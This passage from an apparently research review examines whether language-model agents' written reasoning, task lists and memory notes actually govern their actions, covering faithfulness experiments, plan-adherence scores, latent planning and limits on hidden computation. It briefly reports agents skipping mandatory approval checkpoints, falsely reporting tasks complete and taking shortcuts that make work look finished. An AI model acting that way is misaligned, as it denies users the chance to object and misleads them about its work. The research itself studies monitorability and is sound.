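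Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tried to deal with such corrections. They wrote flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, law and mathematics, and inserted it at the start of the reasoning of 12 open-weight models, which then continued from it. To count as faithful, a model first had to take a consistent position in its reasoning and answer, and explain what had been wrong if it changed position. Second, the inserted text had to change the position of the later reasoning or the answer.

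The models failed in 49.7 per cent of cases, mostly on consistency, and most often in mathematics and code. In a typical failure, the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another without saying why. That is a bad sign for anyone who uses an agent's text to predict its next step. But the figure doesn't mean that the text had no effect half the time, because under Han and colleagues' conditions, a model that openly rejected the planted error and returned to its original answer could meet the first condition and fail the second.

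Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked at individual steps. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's confidence in the right answer fell. If $c$ is the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to its closest rival, the percentage lost is

$$\frac{c_{\text{clean}} - c_{\text{corrupt}}}{|c_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

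On school mathematics problems, the loss was about 96 for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whose margins almost disappeared, and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B, whose margin mostly did. On logic puzzles about invented creatures, it was 84.3 for DeepSeek, 20.6 for Llama and −52.5 for Gemma. Gemma, which solved 99 per cent of the puzzles, became more confident in the right answer when its reasoning was wrong and incomplete. Ye and colleagues take this to mean that Gemma already had the answer and its reasoning interfered. But they also deleted the later steps, so the shorter text, rather than the error, might have raised Gemma's confidence.

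Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence usually peaks 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the text, although the peaks they list range from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. This is later than the halfway point at which preferences settled in the grid. But a step can strongly affect the model's confidence after it has settled on an answer, and a deletion near the end leaves many correct steps in place, as they acknowledge.

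Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from two differences in design. One is whether the model could keep reasoning after the change. The model usually followed the text when Okcu and colleagues forced an immediate choice and when Mouseli and Moayedi supplied finished reasoning, whereas Khanzadeh's agents could still recover. The other difference is whether the model could get the answer without relying on the reasoning text. GPT-4o can recall that humans are warming the planet, but it has to work out a sum, and Khanzadeh's violation rate was far lower in mathematics. Similarly, Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended most on the reasoning text in algebra and logic problems.

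A coding agent falls between these cases. It can recall how date parsers usually fail, but not where a particular project keeps its parser, and it keeps reasoning after every tool result. If someone inserted "the parser is in the settings folder" into its reasoning, it would probably look there, find nothing and search elsewhere. The inserted text would change its next action but not the final repair. An experiment that scores the next action can therefore find an effect that would not appear if it scored the final repair.

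### Which control isolates the content of a plan

Edited reasoning is unusual input, and a model may behave oddly for that reason alone. Ye and colleagues limited this by keeping each corrupted version within two tokens of the original length and rejecting versions to which the model assigned much lower probability. The problem is worse for closed models, whose developers often block direct edits to the reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the flawed reasoning into the conversation instead, these models often treated it as something the user had said. The strongest results so far therefore come from open-weight models, most of them small.

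Rows of dots are a poor control for the same reason, since models rarely see them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole text with a single set of three dots, because earlier work found that repeated filler gives less reliable measurements. This avoids the long row of dots but also removes the extra computation, so it no longer tests whether any text of that length would help. Reasoning from another episode is a better control because it has the length, style and vocabulary of the original reasoning.

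The most informative control swaps the reasoning texts between two histories that differ in one fact. The model wrote both texts, about almost the same situation, and researchers can compare the effects of changing the text and changing the history. To isolate the plan, they also have to separate the text's description of the situation from its conclusion about what to do. Editing only the statements about the lock comes close, because it changes the description but not the conclusion.

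A direct test of a written plan would change its steps and leave every fact unchanged. An agent that has to correct two files, in either order, would suit this test. Researchers could reverse the order in one copy of its reasoning and reword another copy without changing the order. If the agent followed the new order after the reversal and the old order after the rewording, the difference could not be due to the facts, the amount of text or editing alone. Because both orders are equally good, the agent would have no error to correct in the reversed plan.

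These experiments each score an answer, a single move or a single command. They show that reasoning text can direct what a model does next, but they don't show that the model will still be following it three steps later.

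## Whether agents carry out written task lists and notes

Carlsmith also requires a system that chooses a plan to be coherent enough to execute it later. People often fail this condition, for example when they resolve to go to the gym every day and then don't. An agent could fail it too, even if its reasoning text reliably affects its next command. By the time the date-parser agent reaches "rerun the tests", it may have read twenty files and several pages of error messages, and its list may be far back in the context.

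Researchers usually measure plan adherence by comparing an agent's actions with the plan's steps and their order. An agent may match the plan closely only because it usually acts that way, so it helps to know what it does when researchers remove or change the plan.

### A compliance score for repairs

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software. The tasks were real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and the models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan was almost the same as the date-parser agent's: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch.

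However, this plan came from SWE-agent's designers rather than from an agent. They put it in the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives at the start of a run, and Liu and colleagues wrote the variations on it. The study therefore measures how well models follow other people's instructions about how to work. An agent that ignored those instructions might still carry out a plan of its own.

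A program assigned each action to a phase. A new test, for example, counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand and agreed almost perfectly with the program. The compliance score then combines three numbers:

- Coverage, $C$, is the fraction of the plan's phases that occur at least once.
- Order, $O$, depends on when each phase first occurs. It is the size of the largest group of phases that occur in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
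- Fidelity, $F$, is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan leaves out.

$$\text{compliance} = (C \times O \times F)^{1/3}$$

In one run, the agent spent its first four steps trying to reproduce the bug. It looked for the relevant code in steps 5 to 7, edited at step 8 and began validating at step 10. All four of the plan's phases occurred and there were no others, so coverage and fidelity are both 1. Listed in the plan's order, the phases began at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Three of these four numbers, 1, 8 and 10, are in increasing order, so the order score is 0.75. The compliance score is the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 1, or about 0.91, although the patch didn't fix the bug.

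A second agent went straight from navigation to patching and submitted the result, which also failed. Its coverage is 0.5, and so is its order score, because a missing phase can't be in the right place. The formula gives about 0.63, so skipping a phase lowers the score more than misplacing one. The score doesn't measure how well the agent carried out each phase, so a worthless test would still count as validation.

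### Removing, altering and repeating the plan

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small usually went through the phases in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction when the problem was easy. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often omitted or reordered phases, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still worked through much the same phases, so its high compliance is weak evidence that it uses the plan. The DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigation to patching. All four models solved fewer problems without the plan, and the drop was largest for the DeepSeek models, which had complied poorly with it. A plan can evidently influence an agent that doesn't follow it closely.

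In another variation, the plan left out only bug reproduction. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini then reproduced bugs less consistently than they had with no plan. This is good evidence that the plan's content affected them, because a mere habit of reproducing bugs would have continued despite the omission. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more harm than no plan. That conclusion is uncertain for DeepSeek-R1, because in 349 cases the model began producing tool calls in the wrong format, which has little to do with repairing software.

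They also told the agents to patch first and reproduce the bug afterwards, which is close to the test of reversing an agent's steps. Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug first. On the problems it solved, its average order score was 0.75, the score an agent gets if it ignores the change and follows the original order. But reproducing a bug first is the better order, because it confirms that the bug exists and helps to locate it, so we can't tell whether Devstral-small didn't follow the instruction because it was poor or simply followed its usual order.

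Repeating the plan every five steps made DeepSeek-V3 comply with it more, left compliance about the same in the other three models, and helped all four solve more problems. Liu and colleagues think the plan loses influence as the context fills with files and error messages. The scaffold in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) deals with this by showing the model its own task list before every turn.

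Compliance was 13 per cent lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, whose problems are harder and less likely to have been in the models' training data. That figure comes from only 31 problems, because the researchers left out those that none of the models could solve with the standard plan. The DeepSeek models in particular spent most of their effort on repeated navigation and patching, and often did not reach validation.

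### Plans that the model wrote

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models that wrote their own plans. The tasks were household chores in the text simulation ALFWorld, website tasks from Mind2Web and WebArena, and SWE-bench Verified. The model first chose one of four kinds of plan: a fixed list, a list to revise after each step, a set of subgoals, or several alternative plans. It then wrote the plan and acted one step at a time with the plan in its context.

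A program checked whether each step had a matching action and whether the matches came in the declared order. A run passed only if every step the program could check had a match, though the agent could take other actions between steps. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed.

| Tasks | Model | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 |
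| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 |
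| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 |

On three of the four sets, the models carried out their whole plan in order in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs. On the fourth, WebArena, the range was 42 to 68 per cent in the paper's table, but the main text gives higher figures. The models carried out plans of more than seven steps in full and in order even less often, and almost never on ALFWorld.

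Some decline in pass rate with plan length is unavoidable when a single missed step fails the whole run. If an agent were equally likely to carry out each step however long the plan, a pass rate of 37 per cent for plans of four or five steps would imply roughly 24 per cent for six or seven. DeepSeek-V4's rate on ALFWorld fell to 21 per cent, close to that estimate. Gemma-4's fell from 50 to 5 per cent, where the same calculation predicts 36, so something else must have gone wrong on its longer plans. It may have run out of actions, since every agent was limited to 24.

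The percentages are also rough. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on 71. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with each other was 0.35, and the program's agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34. People evidently also find it hard to decide whether "go to that location" matches what an agent did.

The text may still help keep an agent to a plan, despite the low rates. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent normally has a separate store for its commitments. When the experimenters removed only this store, the agent abandoned its own plan in almost every cycle of its loop. But none of the agents in that experiment completed their tasks, so a more capable agent might depend less on the store.

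### When code enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built versions in which code enforces the plan's structure. If a plan has subgoals, for example, the scaffold hands out one at a time and collects the results. They report that, with whichever enforced structure worked best, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on ALFWorld nearly doubled, from 0.48 to 0.92. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.44. The table also includes the model's success rates with no written plan and with an enforced fixed list.

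| Tasks | No written plan | Advisory plan | Enforced fixed list | Best enforced structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.92 (alternative plans) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 (subgoals) |
| Mind2Web | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 (alternative plans) |
| WebArena | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.58 (alternative plans) |

Writing an advisory plan barely changed DeepSeek-V4's success, as one would expect if the model often didn't use it. But enforcement alone doesn't explain the large gains, because a fixed list that the agent couldn't revise helped only modestly on ALFWorld and did worse than an advisory plan on WebArena. The 0.92 figure comes from a scaffold that has the model write about three plans, tries each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the best attempt. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts, but not all of it, because this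 method still beat three unplanned attempts with the same judge by 0.12 to 0.38 on ALFWorld, depending on the model.

The enforced runs don't show whether the model adheres to plans. A scaffold that withholds "change the code" until the agent has reproduced the failure will produce those steps in that order with any model, including one that would otherwise have skipped a step. For this reason, Oota and colleagues don't score these runs for order. The model's own contribution is what it does within each step and whether it finishes. With an enforced fixed list, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step in 59 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks before reaching the action limit.

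### When an agent should leave its plan

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found 763 user reports (11.5 per cent of the total) of an agent leaving the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user, but only 35 of an agent failing to adapt when circumstances changed. People probably notice a broken agreement more easily than a missed chance to adapt, so the real difference may be smaller.

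Liu and colleagues don't regard strict compliance as the aim, and some of their cases show why. Across the four models, agents consistently solved a problem without the plan and consistently failed with it in 31 cases. In the cases they inspected, the agent would have been right to leave the plan, because it had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug but written an incorrect test, and then kept changing the patch to satisfy that test. They warn that the agents may have succeeded without the plan because they had seen the solutions in training. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about compliance, that an agent told to follow an incorrect plan may be unable to recover from it.

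In one of Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the agent had to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. It had written one plan for finding the tomato in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then sensibly switched to the second plan and took the tomato from the countertop. It then spent sixteen actions at the microwave, opening it, closing it and examining the tomato, and never went to the garbage can, which looks like a failure.

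Bratman's account of plans gives a way to separate such cases. A plan settles a question until there is a reason to reopen it, so we should look at what the agent learned between making the plan and departing from it. The tomato agent departed from its plan after looking in the fridge. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug when the report already contained the information needed to find the fault. The reason also has to be strong enough to justify the change. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) compares the value of repairing a plan, making a new one and giving up. For example, if a new plan is worth less than giving up, the agent should repair the old plan only while repair is worth more than giving up.

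This kind of reason is harder to find when the agent skips a check. In *AgentLens* (2026), at least 15 of 32 reviews of coding agents reported skipped or merged steps, edits before approval, or failures to stop at mandatory checkpoints. One agent jumped from step 2 to step 8. A checkpoint gives the user a chance to object, so an agent shouldn't skip it merely because it is confident in its work. In *VISTA* (2026), agents building web apps were told to compare each page with the design after writing it, but they made no such comparison in 73 per cent of runs. The same agents generally followed instructions about which software to build with. Agents may skip checks partly because a missing check leaves no trace in the finished product.

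Whether an agent succeeds doesn't show whether it followed its plan, since it can abandon a good plan and succeed by luck, or follow a bad plan and fail. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) compares agents' tool calls with known solutions to each task, and attributes 72.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures to departing from all of those solutions after a promising start. An agent could do this while faithfully carrying out a mistaken plan, so we also need to compare its actions with its own plan.

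We also can't rely on the agent's own account of its work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to recheck a piece of work item by item. The agent reported that all 10 tasks were complete, but the developer immediately hit an error because a database column was missing. False reports like this may be uncommon among recent agents. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small coding jobs, each with a shortcut that made the work look finished. Over 12 runs each, the worst configuration took the shortcut and reported the job as done twice, and most never did.

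A better experiment would rerun the agent from the point where it left the plan. Suppose the date-parser agent skips "rerun the tests" after seeing a message that the test program is broken. If we replace the message with a normal one and the agent now runs the tests, it had been responding to the message. If it still skips them, we could repeat the list and see whether the agent goes back to following it. If it does, it had probably lost track of its plan; if not, it may never have adopted that step. DeepSeek-V3 complied more after reminders, which suggests that at least some of its departures came from losing track of the plan.

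### Acting before the plan is complete

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, compared writing a whole plan with acting one step at a time. They described 50 tasks in ordinary English, such as moving packages by truck and aeroplane or assigning patients to hospital beds. Each task also had a hidden formal model that listed the preconditions and effects of every action, much as STRIPS did, so a program could check every action and determine whether the goal was achievable.

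In the offline version, the model had to write a complete plan. In the online version, it acted through tool calls and could check the current state at any time, but an action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt. GPT-4o had the best result in both versions, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (about 78 per cent) offline and 16 (40 per cent) online.

The environment can't explain this difference, because an online agent could fetch the full task description with four calls, write the same plan it would have written offline, and carry it out. The call limit always allowed enough calls to carry out an optimal plan and check the state before every action. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents did worse because they committed to actions before they had a complete plan. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3 per cent of actions, although the instructions advised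 checking when unsure.

These agents were therefore not abandoning good written plans, since in many cases they probably never had a whole plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare the agents to David Kinny and Michael Georgeff's "bold agents", which carry on with a plan without stopping to reconsider it.

Ten of the tasks were impossible, some because the only truck in the destination city was missing. The systems recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts (8.9 per cent) and nearly always tried to reach the goal anyway. A rational agent gives up an intention once it believes the goal is out of reach, so this is also a failure of planning. An adherence score would not detect it, because an agent could get a perfect score by carrying out every step of a plan for an impossible task.

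The researchers deliberately used older models without reasoning training (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each) and ran each configuration once. Models that reason at length before acting may behave differently. The same comparison would be informative for those models, because the argument that an online agent can always do as well as an offline one applies to them too.

### Notes that agents remember but don't use

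A memory file adds another way to fail, because the agent has to notice that an old note is relevant. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested this with 1,000 user preferences, which are not plans but are stored in the same way. Suppose a user has mentioned an allergy to pollen. One test asks the agent whether the user has any seasonal allergies. The other asks it to suggest a place and a packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning the allergy. The utilisation rate is the share of correctly recalled preferences that the agent also takes into account:

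$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{recalled and acted on}}{\text{all recalled}}$$

None of the 16 systems scored above about two-thirds. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recalled 99.3 per cent of the preferences that users had stated outright. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16.3 per cent of what it recalled when it had the whole conversation in its context, and on 54.6 per cent when a separate memory program had extracted the facts, so the form in which a system stores a note matters. Preferences about health and therapy had the lowest rates.

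A preference that the agent can recall on request is stored and its content is readily available, so it passes some of the tests for explicit representation. But in at least a third of cases, on average, nothing in the agent's behaviour showed that the preference had guided its action. Loading a note from a memory file into the context, or even getting the model to repeat it, is therefore not enough to pass the consumer test.

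Agents may also rely on detailed records more than on summaries. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered agents' stored experience from earlier tasks. The agents depended on full records of past runs but often overlooked or misread condensed versions, partly because these were too vague. The plan in the date-parser file is also very condensed, at four lines.

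### Notes that agents follow and shouldn't

Other agents follow their notes and fail. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language-model judge traced 52 per cent of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong, inapplicable or misused, or the agent had missed a better one. In one ALFWorld task, the agent followed a false stored rule that the task ends once the object is beside a lit lamp, and failed.

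That comes close to meeting the error test. Chance explains some of the other failures. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7 per cent of the time on tasks it had usually solved before. The lessons also helped overall. The average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the researchers' own set of lessons, and 90.2 when the agent could also check each lesson against the run it came from.

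*STRATA* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which an agent doing simulated science experiments retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal. The agent carried out the procedure word for word and scored −100 on a task that an agent without memory could solve.

Agents may ignore a user's allergy yet follow a bad procedure to the letter because the notes differ in how much they leave the agent to work out. A stored procedure is like Cummins's rule to find out whether the appliance is plugged in, whereas an allergy is like the belief that an unplugged appliance won't start, from which the agent must still work out what to do. *STRATA*, which compares memory systems, similarly concludes that concrete procedures are both more helpful and more dangerous than abstract advice because an agent can execute them directly. On this evidence, an agent on a second run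 would be more likely to act on "change the code" than on a remark that the project's dates follow the British order.

To measure what a note adds, researchers also have to separate its effect from that of the evidence behind it. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) has a model write a lesson from an outcome that the experimenters assigned at random. Later sessions of the same model have the same evidence and differ only in the memory item they read, so any difference between their decisions must come from the note.

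Recent models also follow outdated notes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 playing games whose rules it has to discover. In one game, the direction that brings two markers together on level 4 is reversed on level 5 and again on level 6. In all three runs, the agent used the level 4 direction on level 5, where it was wrong. In one run, it corrected the direction stored in its script, used the corrected direction on level 6 and was wrong again. In the other two, it rewrote the script so that the agent had to supply the direction each time, and on level 6 it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions, although its notes still gave the direction as a fact.

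## How much models plan without writing

An agent that skips a step on its list may be following a different plan that it never wrote down. Latent planning is planning that a network does in its activations, without putting it into words. If models do most of their planning this way, a written list may be only a partial copy of the plan, and editing the list could leave the actual plan unchanged. But if a long plan doesn't fit in the activations, the agent has to keep part of it in the text, which strengthens the case for calling the text the agent's plan.

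### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known example of latent planning comes from an experiment on rhyming. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended with "a starving rabbit". The researchers looked at the model's features, which are patterns in its activations that each tend to appear with one concept. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than looking for one only when it reached the last word.

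When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended its line with "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In 25 other poems, they injected a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan its rhymes, or the method may miss some of the features.

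### An accountant

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that predicting a model's later words from its activations isn't enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, its later words are easy to predict, but it doesn't need a plan to write them. They require an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

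- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word later, after at least one other token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for it.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But the model could predict "is" without knowing the capital, so its representation of Austin probably doesn't affect that word, and there would be no backward planning.

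A sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is" tests both conditions. The next word should be "an" only because the word after it is "accountant", so the model has to choose the noun before it writes the article. Hanna and Ameisen tried such sentences on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five were usually right when the answer was "a", which is more common in English. Only the largest was right more than 80 per cent of the time when the answer was "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

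The smaller models sometimes make mistakes even when they can work out the later word. In a similar test, a model reads that there were five dogs and that four of them left, and it has to choose between "is" and "are" before saying how many remain. The smaller models could work out the number but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To test whether a representation of "accountant" caused the models to write "an", the researchers broke the activations down into features and changed those for the planned noun. Setting them to zero made the models less likely to write "an" in sentences they had previously got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences they had got wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help. The changes made almost no difference when the correct word was "a", probably because the models tend to write "a" anyway.

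These features pass some of the tests for explicit representation. Researchers can identify them, later parts of the network respond to them, and changing them changes the output accordingly. But their content is one noun, with no sequence of actions and no goal beyond finishing the sentence.

### Couplets in open-weight models

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for longer plans by having the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The largest model produced a rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. At the end of each first line, the researchers weakened the features for its rhyming sound and strengthened the features for a different sound. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, so these features meet the first condition.

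To test the second condition, they removed the last word from the lines the model had written under this influence and from the original lines. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, the altered lines should have been easier to finish with that rhyme. But when they steered the model towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about equally often from either set of lines.

In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a word slightly before they wrote it, and these features led to set phrases such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

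Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the line about the carrot to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Haiku. It answered, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Their test for planning resembles Hanna and Ameisen's. A feature has to point towards a later word, and suppressing it early has to change the next word, change at least one word in between, and stop the later word from appearing. No feature passed for this couplet. The features for "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word, so the model apparently improvised.

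The same model did plan in some of the 60 programming problems that Nainani and colleagues analysed. One problem was to sort a list of pairs by their second items, which the correct program picks out with a "1". A feature pointing to this "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma eight tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. In other problems, and sometimes at other words in the same program, the model improvised.

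### Information that the model doesn't use

Some activations contain information about a later word, but the model never uses that information. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained simple classifiers to predict the rhyme of a couplet's second line from a model's activations at the line break. This worked well for the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. They then replaced those activations with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme.

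In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activations at the line break produced the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect at any layer, although the classifiers could identify the rhyme from the activations there. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in these two models. Evidently they use information from that word directly, rather than a rhyme already chosen and stored at the line break.

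The figure for Gemma comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between them. But *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a similar result from steering experiments on models from four families, with up to 32 billion parameters. According to Ma and Rui, the last word of the first line was also the one that mattered in most of these models.

An agent without a task list might similarly look back at the user's request and its earlier tool calls whenever it needs a next step, instead of holding the remaining steps in its activations. An observer might still be able to predict those steps from the activations, because the request and the record of past actions largely determine them.

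In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct whole paragraphs from a small Llama model's activations at the paragraph break just before them. Their two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity to the real paragraph. A model given no information scored 0.20, one given the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, and one given all the text before the paragraph scored 0.82.

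Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to reconstruct an outline of the whole document from the model's activations just before it began writing. The reconstruction matched the general subject at least moderately well in 54 per cent of cases, but shared even minimal detail with the real outline in only 24 per cent. They warn that a powerful enough decoder might infer a plan that the model doesn't have. These scores also don't measure whether the model uses the information, so they give at most a rough idea of how far ahead it plans.

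### From eight tokens to a whole repair

All the latent plans that pass a causal test are short. "Accountant" comes one word after the article it affects. The rhyme in Ma and Rui's couplets comes on average eight tokens after the line break, and the "1" in the sorting program comes eight tokens after the comma. By contrast, repairing the date parser takes many tool calls, with pages of code and error messages in between. In the grid world of Okcu and colleagues, the model typically wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before a single move.

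Counting tokens exaggerates the difference somewhat. "Rerun the tests" could be one concept in the activations, like "rabbit", and the model might be able to hold it, or form it again, over many actions. To show this with Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, researchers would have to find a representation of rerunning the tests while the agent is still editing the parser. Suppressing that representation would have to stop the agent from rerunning the tests later and change something the agent does beforehand to prepare for them, such as keeping the test file.

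The models in these experiments are also smaller than those that usually run coding agents, and most had less of the training that might encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that in ordinary training, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else has written. If it wrongly predicts "a", the text still supplies "an", and the model can go on to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own words and actions, so failing to look ahead hurts its results more. They suggest that this may encourage models to plan more.

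### How many steps fit between two words

Experiments on small models can't show how long a latent plan could be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead calculate a limit, called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can do between readable steps, where each operation needs the result of the one before. A thousand people can add a thousand pairs of numbers as quickly as one person adds one pair, but the extra people don't help if each sum needs the answer to the previous one. Similarly, a network can do an enormous number of operations at once, but only a limited number in a row before it produces the next token.

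Brown-Cohen and colleagues count them by breaking a network down into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as adding, multiplying or replacing a negative number with zero. Their small example has one input, two layers of four units, and one output. Units in a layer work at the same time, so the count is the same for one unit as for four.

| Part of the network | Operations in a row | Depth |
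|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply the input by a weight (1), replace a negative result with zero (1) | 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply four inputs by weights (1), add the four products (2), replace a negative result with zero (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply four inputs by weights (1), add the four products (2) | 3 |

Adding four products takes two steps because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two results. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding $n$ numbers this way takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, so a network can become much wider without becoming much deeper.

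The models in this report are nearly all transformers, networks in which every layer can draw on information from earlier tokens. Suppose a transformer has $L$ layers, represents each token with $D$ numbers, and has $T$ tokens in its context. In each layer it has to add up about $D$ numbers in some places and $T$ in others, which gives

$$\text{opaque serial depth} = O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big)$$

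Here $O$ means that the depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. The number of tokens already written affects the depth only through its logarithm, because the depth count restarts at each token that people can read.

For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper bounds by hand:

| Model | Upper bound for $T$ tokens | At the longest context |
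|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the context adds only 20 steps to the largest model's depth. But if the same model writes a hundred tokens of reasoning, it can carry out a chain of more than a million steps, because each new token can take a result from the last layer back to the first. This is the formal version of Levy and colleagues' whiteboard comparison.

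### Why planning may need depth

Planning seems to need a long chain of sequential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of making a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. If some widely believed conjectures in computer science are true, no low-depth circuit can solve this planning problem in general, however much it does in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one forward pass.

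The result describes how the required depth grows with problem size, but not the size of plan at which a particular model runs out of depth. A wide enough network could compare a thousand short plans at once. A model also might not need to search, since it might recall a stock routine like the four steps for the date parser.

An upper bound also can't show how much planning a model does. The definition refers to the shallowest circuit of a reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, and nobody knows how to find that circuit. Researchers therefore count the steps in a circuit they know, and a shallower one may exist. For the Gemma models, an automatic calculator gave figures about 28 per cent higher than hand calculations because it missed some ways to combine operations.

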